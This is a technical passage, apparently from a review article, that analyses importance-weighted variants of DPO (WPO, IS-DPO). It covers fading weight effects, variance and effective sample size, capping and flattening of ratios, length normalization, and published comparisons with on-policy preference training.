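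For a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a margin m, the logistic loss is roughly e^(−m), which never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margin. If each pair had its own parameter and a weight w, its margin after training time t would be about log(1 + wt). A pair with a weight of 10 would then have 3.5 times the margin of a pair with a weight of 1 at t = 1, but only 1.3 times at t = 1,000. The difference between the two margins approaches log 10 ≈ 2.3 while both keep growing. DPO's β changes how fast the margins grow but doesn't stop them, because with one label per pair, no finite margin minimizes the loss once the model can fit every label.

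Later theory supports this account for data that a linear model can separate. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that on such data, weights affect the speed of learning but not the final direction of the solution. Convergence to that direction is very slow, with an error that shrinks only as 1/log t, so the weights can still matter when a short training run ends. Where the data can't be separated, the weights also help determine the final solution, as in the two-pair example.

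Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the weights' lack of effect to the loss function rather than the size of the network. Replacing the loss's exponential tail with one that falls as a power of the margin restored the effect of the weights, and on image data it improved test accuracy over weighted cross-entropy by up to 9%. In the setting they analysed, the weights they proved to work were the cube of the standard importance ratio, so the unbiased ratio is not always the best choice, even when it is known exactly.

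Fine-tuning with DPO usually lasts one or two epochs, ending well before the effect of the weights fades. Developers typically fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four epochs, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiments the most heavily weighted BERT models took more than 100 epochs to stabilize. DPO-like training also appears to stop before the model fits its data. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, policies trained offline with IPO ranked at most about 70% of their training pairs correctly.

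When training lasts one epoch, each pair contributes a single update, and its weight acts like a learning rate for that pair. Weights can therefore affect the outcome even if the network could eventually fit every preference. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) illustrates this with a small network that classified four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183, whereas with weights it had learned both by about step 70. In the paper's theoretical model, training eventually reaches the same end state with or without weights.

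The weights in WPO and IS-DPO therefore probably do influence a typical run, but partly by changing what the model learns first. The size of that influence depends on the learning rate and the stopping point, neither of which appears in the argument for on-policy correction, and longer training could remove it. Byrd and Lipton found that leaving examples out had a lasting effect where down-weighting them did not. The effect of dropping pairs that the policy is unlikely to generate might therefore last longer than that of giving them small weights, but dropping them would also discard anything the model could learn from them.

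### One network for the weights, the reward and the policy

The experiments on the fading effect of weights kept each example's weight fixed, whereas WPO and IS-DPO recompute theirs as the policy changes. The best fit for an explicit reward model may also change with the policy, but Ackermann and colleagues keep the policy fixed during each refit.

In weighted DPO, one network supplies the weights, the reward and the policy, so each update changes all three. Since no gradient passes through the weights, training doesn't minimize any fixed loss. It can converge only to a policy that is the best fit under the weights it produces.

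The three-response example shows how this feedback works. Suppose the data-collecting policy μ generates A and C each 47.5% of the time and B only 5%, so 83% of pairs with two different responses compare A with C. With β = 1 and unlimited labels, training from the uniform reference gives the results below.

| Method | Final probability of B |
|---|---|
| Unweighted DPO | 22% |
| Likelihood weights | 15% |
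| Ratio weights that divide by μ | 63% |
| RLHF with the true reward | 66% |

At the first step, all three responses are equally likely under the policy, so the likelihood weights are equal and training lowers B's probability, as unweighted DPO does. As B becomes less likely, the pairs that contain it lose weight relative to pairs of A and C. Only the pairs with B show that it is the best response, so the error reinforces itself. Dividing the weights by π_ref, as IS-DPO does, gives the same result if no cap applies, because π_ref is uniform here. Dividing them by μ corrects the imbalance from the start and comes close to the RLHF solution.

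Even exact ratio weights don't remove the circularity. With β = 0.1, the policy changes more for a given change in reward, and ratio-weighted training has two stable end points, where the policy produces either B or A almost always. Training that starts from the reference reaches B. But if noisy early updates pushed the probability of A above about 73%, training would continue towards A, because the policy would then produce too few pairs with B to reverse the shift. On-policy DPO would behave the same way, since exact ratio weights reproduce its average loss. Unweighted DPO has a single optimum in this example, but it is a bad one.

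### The claim that the implicit reward needs no correction

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) take the opposite position in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They write that explicit reward models suffer from distribution shift, whereas DPO's implicit reward "remains inherently aligned with the policy throughout optimization". If so, weights would have nothing to correct.

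In one sense the claim is true by definition. Putting the implicit reward β log(π_θ/π_ref) into the formula for the optimal policy gives back π_θ exactly, so every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, even one trained with all its labels reversed. For example, the policy in the first row of the earlier table meets this condition but gives the best response a probability of 9%, and neither the policy nor its implicit reward matches what annotators prefer.

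Qi and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim and don't test it. Their experiments select the training pairs with the smallest difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses. Training on a selected 10% of the data gave better results than training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases, which suggests that implicit rewards carry useful information about stored pairs. However, the rewards typically came from a separate model already trained on preferences, so the result doesn't show how accurately a policy's reward ranks its own new responses.

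There is reason to expect the implicit reward to be less accurate on the responses a policy generates most often, because these tend to be responses whose implicit reward has risen, including those it overrates.

### What researchers have measured

Tang and colleagues came closest to measuring accuracy on fresh samples. They checked how often other models agreed with the gold preference model on pairs saved from their online run. A separately trained preference model was generally much more accurate than a policy of the same size trained offline and used as a classifier, but the preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data. Each curve came from a single run, the loss was IPO, and the samples came from the online policy rather than the offline policy being tested.

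*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models trained on the same preferences. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, and the explicit model was ahead in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most. A more controlled test kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used new responses, which were generated by Llama 3 8B before and after on-policy preference training. The implicit reward of a Gemma 2B model was again less accurate than the explicit one. Because the responses came from another model, this test also did not measure accuracy on the policy's own samples.

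*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap between implicit and explicit rewards to the implicit reward's sensitivity to wording. The researchers trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward remained perfect, while the implicit reward ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly. This can happen because raising the probability of particular tokens can lower the probability of others with the same meaning. The problem isn't general, since implicit rewards trained on UltraFeedback matched or outperformed explicit ones on mathematics and code.

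The paraphrase test is the more relevant one because a policy's new responses are often new wordings of familiar kinds of answer. The test also points to a problem that weights can't easily fix. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed internal representations, Razin and colleagues prove that DPO's implicit reward never gets better than chance at ranking tokens absent from the training data. Weighting the pairs doesn't change this result, because it only rescales updates that have no effect on those tokens' scores.

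None of these studies tested weighted DPO. Ackermann and colleagues define the right quantity, which is the share of pairs from the current policy that a reward model ranks as the gold model does. They found that ratio weights improved it, but only for an explicit reward model in a two-dimensional toy problem. For language models they report win rates, as do the main WPO and IS-DPO results. Weights can raise a win rate by limiting harmful updates or slowing training, without improving the implicit reward. Tang and colleagues found little correlation between a policy's accuracy on the offline pairs and its win rate, so neither can serve as a proxy for the other.

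No published experiment appears to have measured implicit-reward accuracy on a policy's own fresh samples both with and without weights. A test would take fairly few resources. One could train DPO, WPO and ratio-weighted DPO on the same pairs, sample new responses from each model at several checkpoints, and have a gold reward model label them. Each implicit reward should then rank both its own model's samples and a pool from all three, because a model's own samples are harder to rank if they have become very similar.

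## How much variance the weights add

When a few pairs with very large ratio weights dominate a dataset, the model could have learned something else from a different sample of the data. How serious this is depends largely on response length.

### Why the ratio varies more for longer responses

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the ratio between two policies is also a product:

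π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x) = Π_t [π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)/μ(y_t | x, y_<t)].

Small per-token differences compound over the length of a response. If the current policy makes every token 5% more likely than μ did, the ratio for a 200-token response is about 17,000, and if it makes every token 5% less likely, the ratio is about 0.00004.

The log of a response's ratio is the sum of its token log-ratios. If these are independent and each has variance σ², their sum over T tokens has variance Tσ². The ratio is the exponential of this sum, so its variance grows much faster than T. For independent token ratios r with the same distribution, Chen and colleagues give the average squared ratio of a whole response as E[r²]^T. The average of r under μ is 1, so E[r²] is above 1 whenever the policies differ, and the variance grows exponentially with length.

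Token ratios aren't independent in practice, but assuming they are can be a fair approximation. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and tracked the cumulative log-ratio along each response. At all three checkpoints they examined, its standard deviation grew with the square root of the token position, as independence predicts. However, they were comparing a policy with a recent version of itself. If a policy has changed its whole style of answering, the log-ratios within a response will tend to have the same sign, and the variance will grow faster.

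### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

Four pairs with weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size (ESS) of 36/12 = 3. Equal weights would give 4, and putting all the weight on one pair would give 1. A weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of ESS examples, as long as the weights are only weakly correlated with the quantity being averaged.

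Suppose the token log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance 0.01, so that most token ratios lie between 0.8 and 1.2. A pair of 200-token responses has 400 tokens, so its log-weight has a variance of 4. When log-weights are normal with variance v, the effective sample size of a large sample is a fraction e^(−v) of its actual size. Here that is about 1.8%, or 1,150 of 63,000 pairs. The table gives the results for other lengths.

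| Tokens per response | Variance of the pair's log-weight | Effective share | Effective pairs out of 63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 37% | 23,200 |
| 100 | 2 | 14% | 8,500 |
| 200 | 4 | 1.8% | 1,150 |
| 400 | 8 | 0.03% | 21 |

At 200 tokens, the average weight is 1 but the median is only 0.14, and the heaviest 2.3% of pairs hold half the total weight. The gradient from a batch of 64 pairs would be about as noisy as that from one unweighted pair.

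Even so, exact weights could be worth using in this example. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, the weighted average over 63,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.03, compared with 0.004 without weights. Weighting is more accurate if ignoring the shift between policies would bias the average by more than about 0.03.

DPO can move a policy much further than this example assumes. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment on Pythia-410M, the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair fell by a combined 38 on average. An equal fall across all pairs would not change the effective sample size, but a standard deviation of just 4 around that average would reduce the effective share to e^(−16), or about one in nine million. A few pairs would then hold nearly all the weight in any real dataset.

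Exact ratios would probably do even worse on UltraFeedback, because other models wrote its responses. If each token's log-ratio had a standard deviation of 0.5, the log-weight of a pair of 200-token responses would have a variance of 100 before training began. IS-DPO avoids this problem because its weights all start at 1.

### Capping the ratio

As the policy moves away from π_ref, the weights in IS-DPO spread out, and the method limits them with a cap:

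w = min(ratio, ε).

Nguyen and colleagues describe the cap as a maximum weight, but their formula takes the larger of the ratio and ε. That would set a minimum instead, raising the small weights and leaving the large ones unchanged. The formula is probably a misprint, because they also warn that a few pairs can dominate training if ε is too large, which makes sense only for a cap.

In the ablation on the summarization task, a cap of log ε = 1 gave the best win rate, about 92% as measured by the gold reward model, but also the highest KL divergence from the reference policy. A higher cap allows both larger updates and more variance, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

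If log ε is a natural logarithm, the cap is about 2.7. In the 200-token example, this cap would affect only 6.7% of pairs but raise the effective share from 1.8% to 29%. It would also introduce bias, because the capped pairs would hold 37% of the total weight instead of the 69% they should hold. The bias grows with response length. The average weight is 1 at every length without a cap, but the cap lowers it to 0.87 for pairs of 50-token responses, 0.49 at 200 tokens and 0.25 at 400, so long responses count for less.

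A cap also doesn't help when most weights have fallen close to zero, because a few pairs can then dominate with weights below the cap. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on responses up to 10 updates old, with each response's ratio capped at 8. The effective sample size collapsed first, then the KL divergence between the old and current policies jumped and accuracy dropped sharply.

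Their remedy scales the learning rate with the square root of the effective share and subtracts a baseline from the reward to minimize variance. With it, the model solved 71.6% of a set of 500 competition problems, close to the 72.0% it reached when trained on fresh responses. In the 200-token example, the same rule would cut the learning rate to about a seventh of its original value. IS-DPO has no such rule, yet Nguyen and colleagues saw no collapse, possibly because its weights shrink overall as the policy moves away from the data, so even the dominant pairs produce smaller updates.

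IS-DPO's weighted loss probably can't be close to the true on-policy loss, because IS-DPO moves the policy too far from its reference. Chen and colleagues cite results showing that the number of samples importance sampling needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence. At low β, IS-DPO stopped moving away from its reference at a KL divergence of about 30, and e^30 is about 10 trillion, far more than the number of pairs in any preference dataset.

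### Flattening the ratio

Ackermann and colleagues reduce variance by raising each pair's ratio to a power η between 0 and 1, which multiplies the variance of the log-weight by η². Their reason for wanting smaller weights appears in their error bound for a reward model trained with exact ratio weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

excess loss ≤ 4W · R_n + W · C · √((2/n) · ln(2/δ)).

The excess loss is how much worse the trained reward model does on the current policy's pairs than the best model of its kind. W is the largest weight, C the largest possible loss on one pair, and n the number of pairs. R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily this kind of model can fit random noise. It shrinks as n grows. Without weights or a shift in policy, the same bound holds with W = 1.

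Both terms are proportional to W. The second shrinks only with the square root of n, so offsetting a largest weight of 10 takes 100 times as many pairs. With rewards between −1 and 1, 63,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.023 when W = 1. In the 200-token example, the largest weight in a dataset of this size would typically be around 550, which raises the term to about 13. The loss on a pair can't exceed 2.13, so a bound this large is uninformative. This is a worst-case result, and the effective sample size is a better guide to typical noise.

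Ackermann and colleagues used η = 0.001 in all their language-model experiments except a test of other settings. With this value, a pair whose ratio is e^(−100) gets a weight of e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, instead of practically zero. They also replaced the denominator with a mixture of 90% SFT policy and 10% current policy, which limits the ratio to 10 before flattening and the final weight to 1.002. The bound for these weights is almost as tight as without weighting, but it no longer applies to the on-policy loss because the loss with flattened weights estimates a different quantity, a bias that Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge.

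They compare η = 0.001 to taking a geometric mean of the token ratios in a 106-token response. The geometric mean uses an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, so their flattening is roughly nine times stronger.

The next table gives their results for four exponents without the mixture, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on summarization. The middle column shows the same ratio, e^(−100), raised to each exponent.

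| Exponent η | Weight of a pair with ratio e^(−100) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 0.74 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 72.2% |
| Ordinary PPO | – | 64.4% |

These numbers show no trend. Each comes from a single run, and in the main experiments the same method varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. All four exponents beat ordinary PPO, but those runs also used the new KL reference, which accounted for most of the gain in the separate ablation. The weights may therefore have contributed little, which would not be surprising when they are nearly equal. The results also show no sign that stronger weights do harm up to η = 0.03. Ackermann and colleagues used unflattened ratios only in their two-dimensional toy problem.

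### Length normalization exchanges variance for bias

A third way to reduce variance is to average each response's token log-ratios. GSPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, does this by using the geometric mean of the token ratios as the weight. In the 200-token example, this cuts the variance of a pair's log-weight from 4 to 0.0001 and raises the effective share to about 99.99%.

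The weights are now stable because they are nearly equal across pairs. The table compares the treatments on this example. Its last column compares a pair whose log-ratio is two standard deviations above average with one that is two below.

| Weight | Effective share | Weight of the high pair relative to the low pair |
|---|---|---|
| Full ratio | 1.8% | 2,981 |
| Ratio capped at 2.7 | 29% | 1,097 |
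| Square root of the ratio | 37% | 55 |
| Length-normalized ratio | 99.99% | 1.04 |
| Ratio to the power 0.001 | over 99.99% | 1.01 |

The square root is one of many possible exponents between the extremes. Neither Ackermann and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested such an exponent.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a length-normalized ratio is a biased importance weight. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, work out which distribution it actually represents. For responses of T tokens, weighting data from μ by the normalized ratio is equivalent to sampling from a distribution proportional to

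μ(y|x)^(1−1/T) · π_θ(y|x)^(1/T).

As the response length T grows, the distribution produced by length-normalized weights approaches μ. In the earlier two-response example, μ generates B 20% of the time and the current policy generates it 60% of the time. If both responses have 200 tokens, length-normalized weights raise B's share of the data from 20% to 20.1%.

Normalization can also give short and long responses the same weight when their true ratios are very different. With an average token log-ratio of −0.01, a 50-token response has a ratio of 0.61 and a 500-token response has a ratio of 0.007, but both get a normalized weight of 0.99.

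Nearly equal weights don't guarantee stable training either. Shen and colleagues multiply each update by a smooth function of the full ratio that falls towards zero when the ratio is very small or very large. When they length-normalized the ratio first, training collapsed after about 350 steps, but it stayed stable without normalization. They attribute the collapse to long responses dominating the gradient. Another likely factor is that normalized ratios all lie close to 1, where the function hardly reduces the updates.

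Zhang and colleagues reduce variance without this bias by weighting each token's update only by the ratio of the text up to that token. Including later tokens would add noise to the weight without changing the average. This works if a token's contribution to the gradient depends only on the text so far. In DPO, the σ factor depends on both complete responses, so the method doesn't apply directly.

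WPO's weights have the same geometric-mean form, but they use token probabilities instead of token ratios. Leaving out the denominator makes raw likelihood weights vary even more than full ratios, because most token ratios between similar policies are close to 1, while token probabilities can range from nearly 1 to below 0.001.

After length normalization, the weights still vary, mainly because some responses are more predictable throughout than others. If the log of a response's weight has a standard deviation of 0.3, the effective share is about 84% when the two weights in a pair are independent and 70% when they always rise and fall together. Either way, WPO's 63,000 pairs would have an effective sample size of more than 40,000.

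Likelihood weights are therefore still subject to the variance limit. WPO keeps variance low by leaving out μ and flattening the remaining weights, but both choices introduce bias. This may be reasonable if much of WPO's benefit comes from damping updates on unlikely rejected responses, since that doesn't require an unbiased estimate of the on-policy loss.

There is little published evidence on whether weighting makes training itself less predictable. On summarization with Pythia-1B, Ackermann and colleagues found a standard deviation between seeds of 2.2 points for WPO and 0.7 for DPO. On Anthropic-HH, Nguyen and colleagues found 0.9 for IS-DPO and 0.6 for DPO. The weighted method varied more in both comparisons, as expected, but with three seeds per method, one standard deviation would have to be more than four times the other for the difference to be convincing.

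### Low variance does not mean good coverage

Chen and colleagues warn against mistaking missing coverage for high variance, because capping the weights can reduce an estimate's variance but can't supply what the data lacks.

The effective sample size doesn't reveal missing responses. In the earlier example where the data lacked response C, every stored pair ends up with the same ratio weight, about 0.06, so the effective share is 100% even though the policy now writes C 80% of the time.

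The average weight can reveal the problem. If the pairs are a random sample from the policy in the denominator and cover everything the current policy writes, the uncapped ratios should average 1. In this example they average 0.06. Length normalization makes this shortfall hard to see, because with 200-token responses the average would be 0.99.

The falling average ratio in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments is consistent with a policy moving away from its data. It doesn't show whether the reference policy gave the new responses zero probability or just too little for any to appear in the sample, but the difference is only one of degree for a softmax model, which gives every response some probability.

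## How the gains compare with on-policy sampling

Computing a weight takes almost no time, so even a small gain can be worthwhile. Whether weighting can replace new samples depends on how much new samples would have improved the same model. Zhou and colleagues made the most direct comparison, training the same two models on off-policy, on-policy and hybrid data.

### Weighting beside hybrid data

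The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five seeds. The off-policy data is UltraFeedback. For some prompts, no two responses met the scoring rule for hybrid data, so the last row uses UltraFeedback pairs for those prompts.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| DPO, off-policy data | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| WPO, off-policy data | 24.4% | 33.8% |
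| DPO, hybrid data | 37.9% | 44.2% |
| WPO, hybrid data | 42.0% | 45.8% |
| WPO, hybrid data plus UltraFeedback | 43.1% | 48.6% |

On Mistral, switching to on-policy data improved on off-policy DPO by 17.3 points, more than four times the gain from weighting. Combining the two gained 21.4 points. On Llama, switching to on-policy data gained 16.0 points and weighting gained 5.6.

The hybrid data also includes GPT-4 Turbo's responses and scores, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline, so a model trained on its responses and scores is likely to learn the style that the benchmark rewards. One could separate these effects by having GPT-4 Turbo relabel the UltraFeedback pairs, and by leaving its responses out of the hybrid data.

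Zhou and colleagues also trained both models with WPO using only on-policy pairs. On-policy data beat off-policy data for Llama but did slightly worse for Mistral. They attribute this difference to the lower quality of Mistral's own samples, which teach it to imitate mediocre responses. Hybrid data was best for both models. Since Mistral's own samples were no better than UltraFeedback as training data, most of its large gain from hybrid data must depend on what GPT-4 Turbo contributed.

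If WPO works by imitating on-policy data, its advantage over DPO should shrink on hybrid data, where most of the candidate responses come from the model itself. On Llama, the advantage fell from 5.6 points to 1.6, a larger drop than variation between seeds can explain. On Mistral, it stayed about the same, going from 3.8 points to 4.1. Perhaps few of Mistral's own responses scored high enough to be chosen, so GPT-4 Turbo supplied most of the chosen responses and the pairs remained partly off-policy. However, the single-factor experiments count against this explanation, because the weight on the chosen response helped little in them.

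Zhou and colleagues concede that WPO "does not fully bridge the performance gap between off-policy and on-policy RL". This is clearly true for Llama, but Mistral had no such gap to close. On Mistral, WPO with stored pairs did slightly better than WPO with the model's own samples, and still beat DPO by 3.8 points.

WPO's best-known result, a length-controlled win rate of 76.7%, also comes from hybrid data. Zhou and colleagues applied nearly the same method to Gemma-2-9b-it, but used the reward model ArmoRM to pick the best and worst responses as a pair. Without a DPO model trained on the same pairs, nobody can tell how much the weights contributed.

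### Independent tests of WPO

Ackermann and colleagues compared WPO with DPO and with methods that sample during training, in six combinations of task and model. The table gives win rates against reference responses, judged by the gold reward model. The online baseline is PPO, except for Pythia 6.9B, which uses GRPO, a related algorithm that doesn't need a value network. OCRM is their own method, here with two weighted refits of the reward model.

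| Task and model | Before | DPO | WPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
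| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

WPO scores below DPO in three of the six rows, although Ackermann and colleagues describe its improvement over DPO as consistent. Its average advantage is 0.1 points. Only the first row uses more than one seed. Over its three seeds, WPO gained 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.3. The other differences, from −3.1 to +1.2 points, come from single runs and are no larger than a change of seed might produce.

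WPO might gain less here than in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues for several reasons. The SFT model generated the pairs, so the data was on-policy at the first step and the weights only had to correct for later drift. Ackermann and colleagues also used the length-normalized weights without alignment, which had gained only 1.4 points over DPO on Mistral. They set β to 0.1, while Zhou and colleagues used 0.01. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its reference, so the weights have less to correct or dampen.

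Training on new samples didn't reliably beat DPO either. PPO or GRPO beat DPO in three rows and lost to it in three, including a 17.5-point loss on Pythia 2.8B. Unlike DPO, these methods also use a separate reward model and an explicit KL penalty, so the results don't measure the effect of sampling alone. OCRM beat DPO in every row, by 1.9 to 29.9 points, but much of its advantage over PPO on Pythia 1B came from its changed KL penalty.

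Ackermann and colleagues trained the DPO and WPO models on 100,000 pairs and PPO on 300,000 samples. They stopped the two offline methods early because longer training made both worse. They suggest that the models may overfit to the training prompts, but did not test this. WPO's likelihood weights did not prevent the decline. In separate experiments on a similar task, IS-DPO's ratio weights appeared to prevent one.

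*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, by Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), tested WPO on models that turn text into speech by predicting sound tokens, much as a language model predicts words. In each pair, the chosen response was expert speech, either a human recording or the output of a stronger synthesizer, Qwen3-TTS, and the rejected response was the model's own attempt. The table shows word error rates on two test sets, LibriTTS and SEED. Before training, CosyVoice had error rates of 3.87% and 4.27%, and GPT-SoVITS had 9.50% and 4.27%.

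| Model, expert and β | LibriTTS, DPO | LibriTTS, WPO | SEED, DPO | SEED, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings, 0.1 | 4.59% | 4.81% | 6.33% | 6.58% |
| CosyVoice, recordings, 0.01 | 29.78% | 25.57% | 63.02% | 49.08% |
| CosyVoice, synthesizer, 0.1 | 3.27% | 3.22% | 2.60% | 3.29% |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings, 0.1 | 18.12% | 13.03% | 5.25% | 4.58% |
| GPT-SoVITS, synthesizer, 0.1 | 7.54% | 7.59% | 4.46% | 4.77% |

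WPO has the lower error rate in five of the ten comparisons, judging by point estimates. But the large differences all favour WPO, and they occur where DPO did the most damage. With β = 0.01, DPO lowered the average log-probability of CosyVoice's original outputs by 22.3 per token, while WPO lowered it by 8.4. A fall of 8.4 per token shrinks WPO's weight on the rejected response, before alignment, by a factor of more than 4,000, so WPO practically stops pushing that response's probability down. Both methods lowered the log-probability of the expert speech by about 3.5 per token.

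This supports the idea that WPO works by damping the push against unlikely rejected responses. But even the damped models were far worse than the untrained one at β = 0.01. Two losses that treat the chosen and rejected scores separately, APO-zero and NCA, kept the LibriTTS error rate between 3.67% and 3.77% at both values of β without a likelihood weight. The setup also has the flaw that *AIR* exposed, because the model's own output is always the rejected one.

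### How the number of labels changes the comparison

Ackermann and colleagues repeated the Pythia 1B summarization runs with smaller labelled datasets, using one seed. DPO and WPO did better than the online methods when labels were scarce, but worse when labels were plentiful. With few labels, PPO's reward model is probably less accurate, and PPO then trains the policy to exploit the reward model's errors. DPO uses the same labels but changes the policy less.

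*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) found a similar pattern when tuning a model that predicts protein structures. An oracle scores the predicted structures, and each method has a budget of scores it can use. Online DPO uses its scores on new predictions as the model improves. With a budget of 100 scores, online and offline DPO performed about equally. With 1,000, online DPO reached a mean TM-score of 0.708 (where 1 is a perfect match to the known structure), while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget.

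Both methods had the same number of labels, so that can't explain this gap. The gap is also expected from the coverage argument, since ten times as many labels on the starting model's predictions brought almost no improvement. The experiment used five seeds but only one protein, and its labels came from an oracle, which is better than the labellers most language-model developers have.

### When a model's own samples are poor training data

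The strongest evidence that on-policy data isn't always the right target comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*. They trained several models with DPO for two rounds, using either UltraFeedback responses or fresh samples from the current model in each round. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Zephyr is a version of Mistral 7B before any preference training, very similar to the Mistral model of Zhou and colleagues.

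| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

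In the first round, Llama gained 9.45 points from on-policy data and 3.14 from off-policy data. Zephyr gained more from off-policy data (12.65 points) than from on-policy data (5.58). But after Zephyr's first off-policy round, a second one added only 3.00 points, while an on-policy round added 12.51. Zephyr did best with off-policy data followed by on-policy data, and worst with two on-policy rounds. Phi-2 hardly improved with either kind, and most of its differences are within the benchmark's noise.

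Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the model has learned little about the labeller's preferences and rarely generates responses that the labeller would rate highly. Training on comparisons of its own samples improves it little, so it needs diverse responses from other sources. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, the model can already generate good responses, and it improves more from comparisons between high-quality responses, which its own samples now provide.

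To separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of which model generated the responses, the researchers built a third dataset for Zephyr from Llama 3's responses. These were off-policy for Zephyr, and were better but less diverse than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, training on this dataset gained 5.4 points, about the same as training on Zephyr's own samples and less than half the gain from UltraFeedback. After a round of UltraFeedback, it gained 8.6 points, much more than a second round of UltraFeedback did. So a large part of the apparent advantage of on-policy data in the second round didn't depend on Zephyr having generated the responses. Training on Zephyr's own samples still gained about 4 points more than training on Llama 3's, although without the length correction both models scored about 37%.

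The stages would explain little if one could identify them only from the results, so Sun and colleagues propose a way to predict them. For each prompt, they compare two of the model's own responses with two stored ones, four comparisons in all, and let the preference model decide each. If the stored responses win more than half of the comparisons, the model is in the first stage and should train on stored data. The model's own responses won 62% of the comparisons for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. After a round of off-policy training, Zephyr's share rose to 66%. (The paper's formula gives the share won by the stored responses, but its algorithm and conclusions fit only the opposite reading.)

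The rule picked the better kind of data in 14 of 15 cases across five models, although many of the differences were small. It failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round, when Zephyr's own responses won 58% of the comparisons but training on stored data improved the model more. It also failed with another loss, SLiC-HF. After Llama trained on off-policy data, its own responses won 66% of the time, but an on-policy round then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

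These results make it harder to explain WPO's gain as the result of imitating on-policy training. Off-policy DPO scored almost the same on the two closely related Mistral models, 20.6% for Zhou and colleagues and 20.8% for Sun and colleagues. On-policy DPO scored only 13.7%, so a method that made stored pairs act like on-policy ones should have lowered the score, but WPO raised it to 24.4%. The comparison is rough because the labellers and training settings differed, but weakening harmful updates would explain the gain better. A cleaner test would be to add WPO to the two-round experiment and check whether its gain over DPO is larger in the rounds where on-policy data helps.

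### Adding only some new samples

Developers may be able to combine stored and new responses if the two are useful for different things. Pan and colleagues replaced part of an UltraFeedback dataset with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model they were training, Tulu 3 8B SFT. With high-quality chosen responses, replacing 10% of the data raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2%. With low-quality chosen responses, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7% with 10% replaced, and to 27.4% with 20%. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems also rose slightly, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, fell by about two points when the chosen responses were high-quality.

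The 4.9-point gain is about as large as WPO's gain over DPO on off-policy data, and achieving it required new samples for only about a tenth of the prompts. It is also consistent with the finding that being on-policy matters more for rejected responses than for chosen ones.

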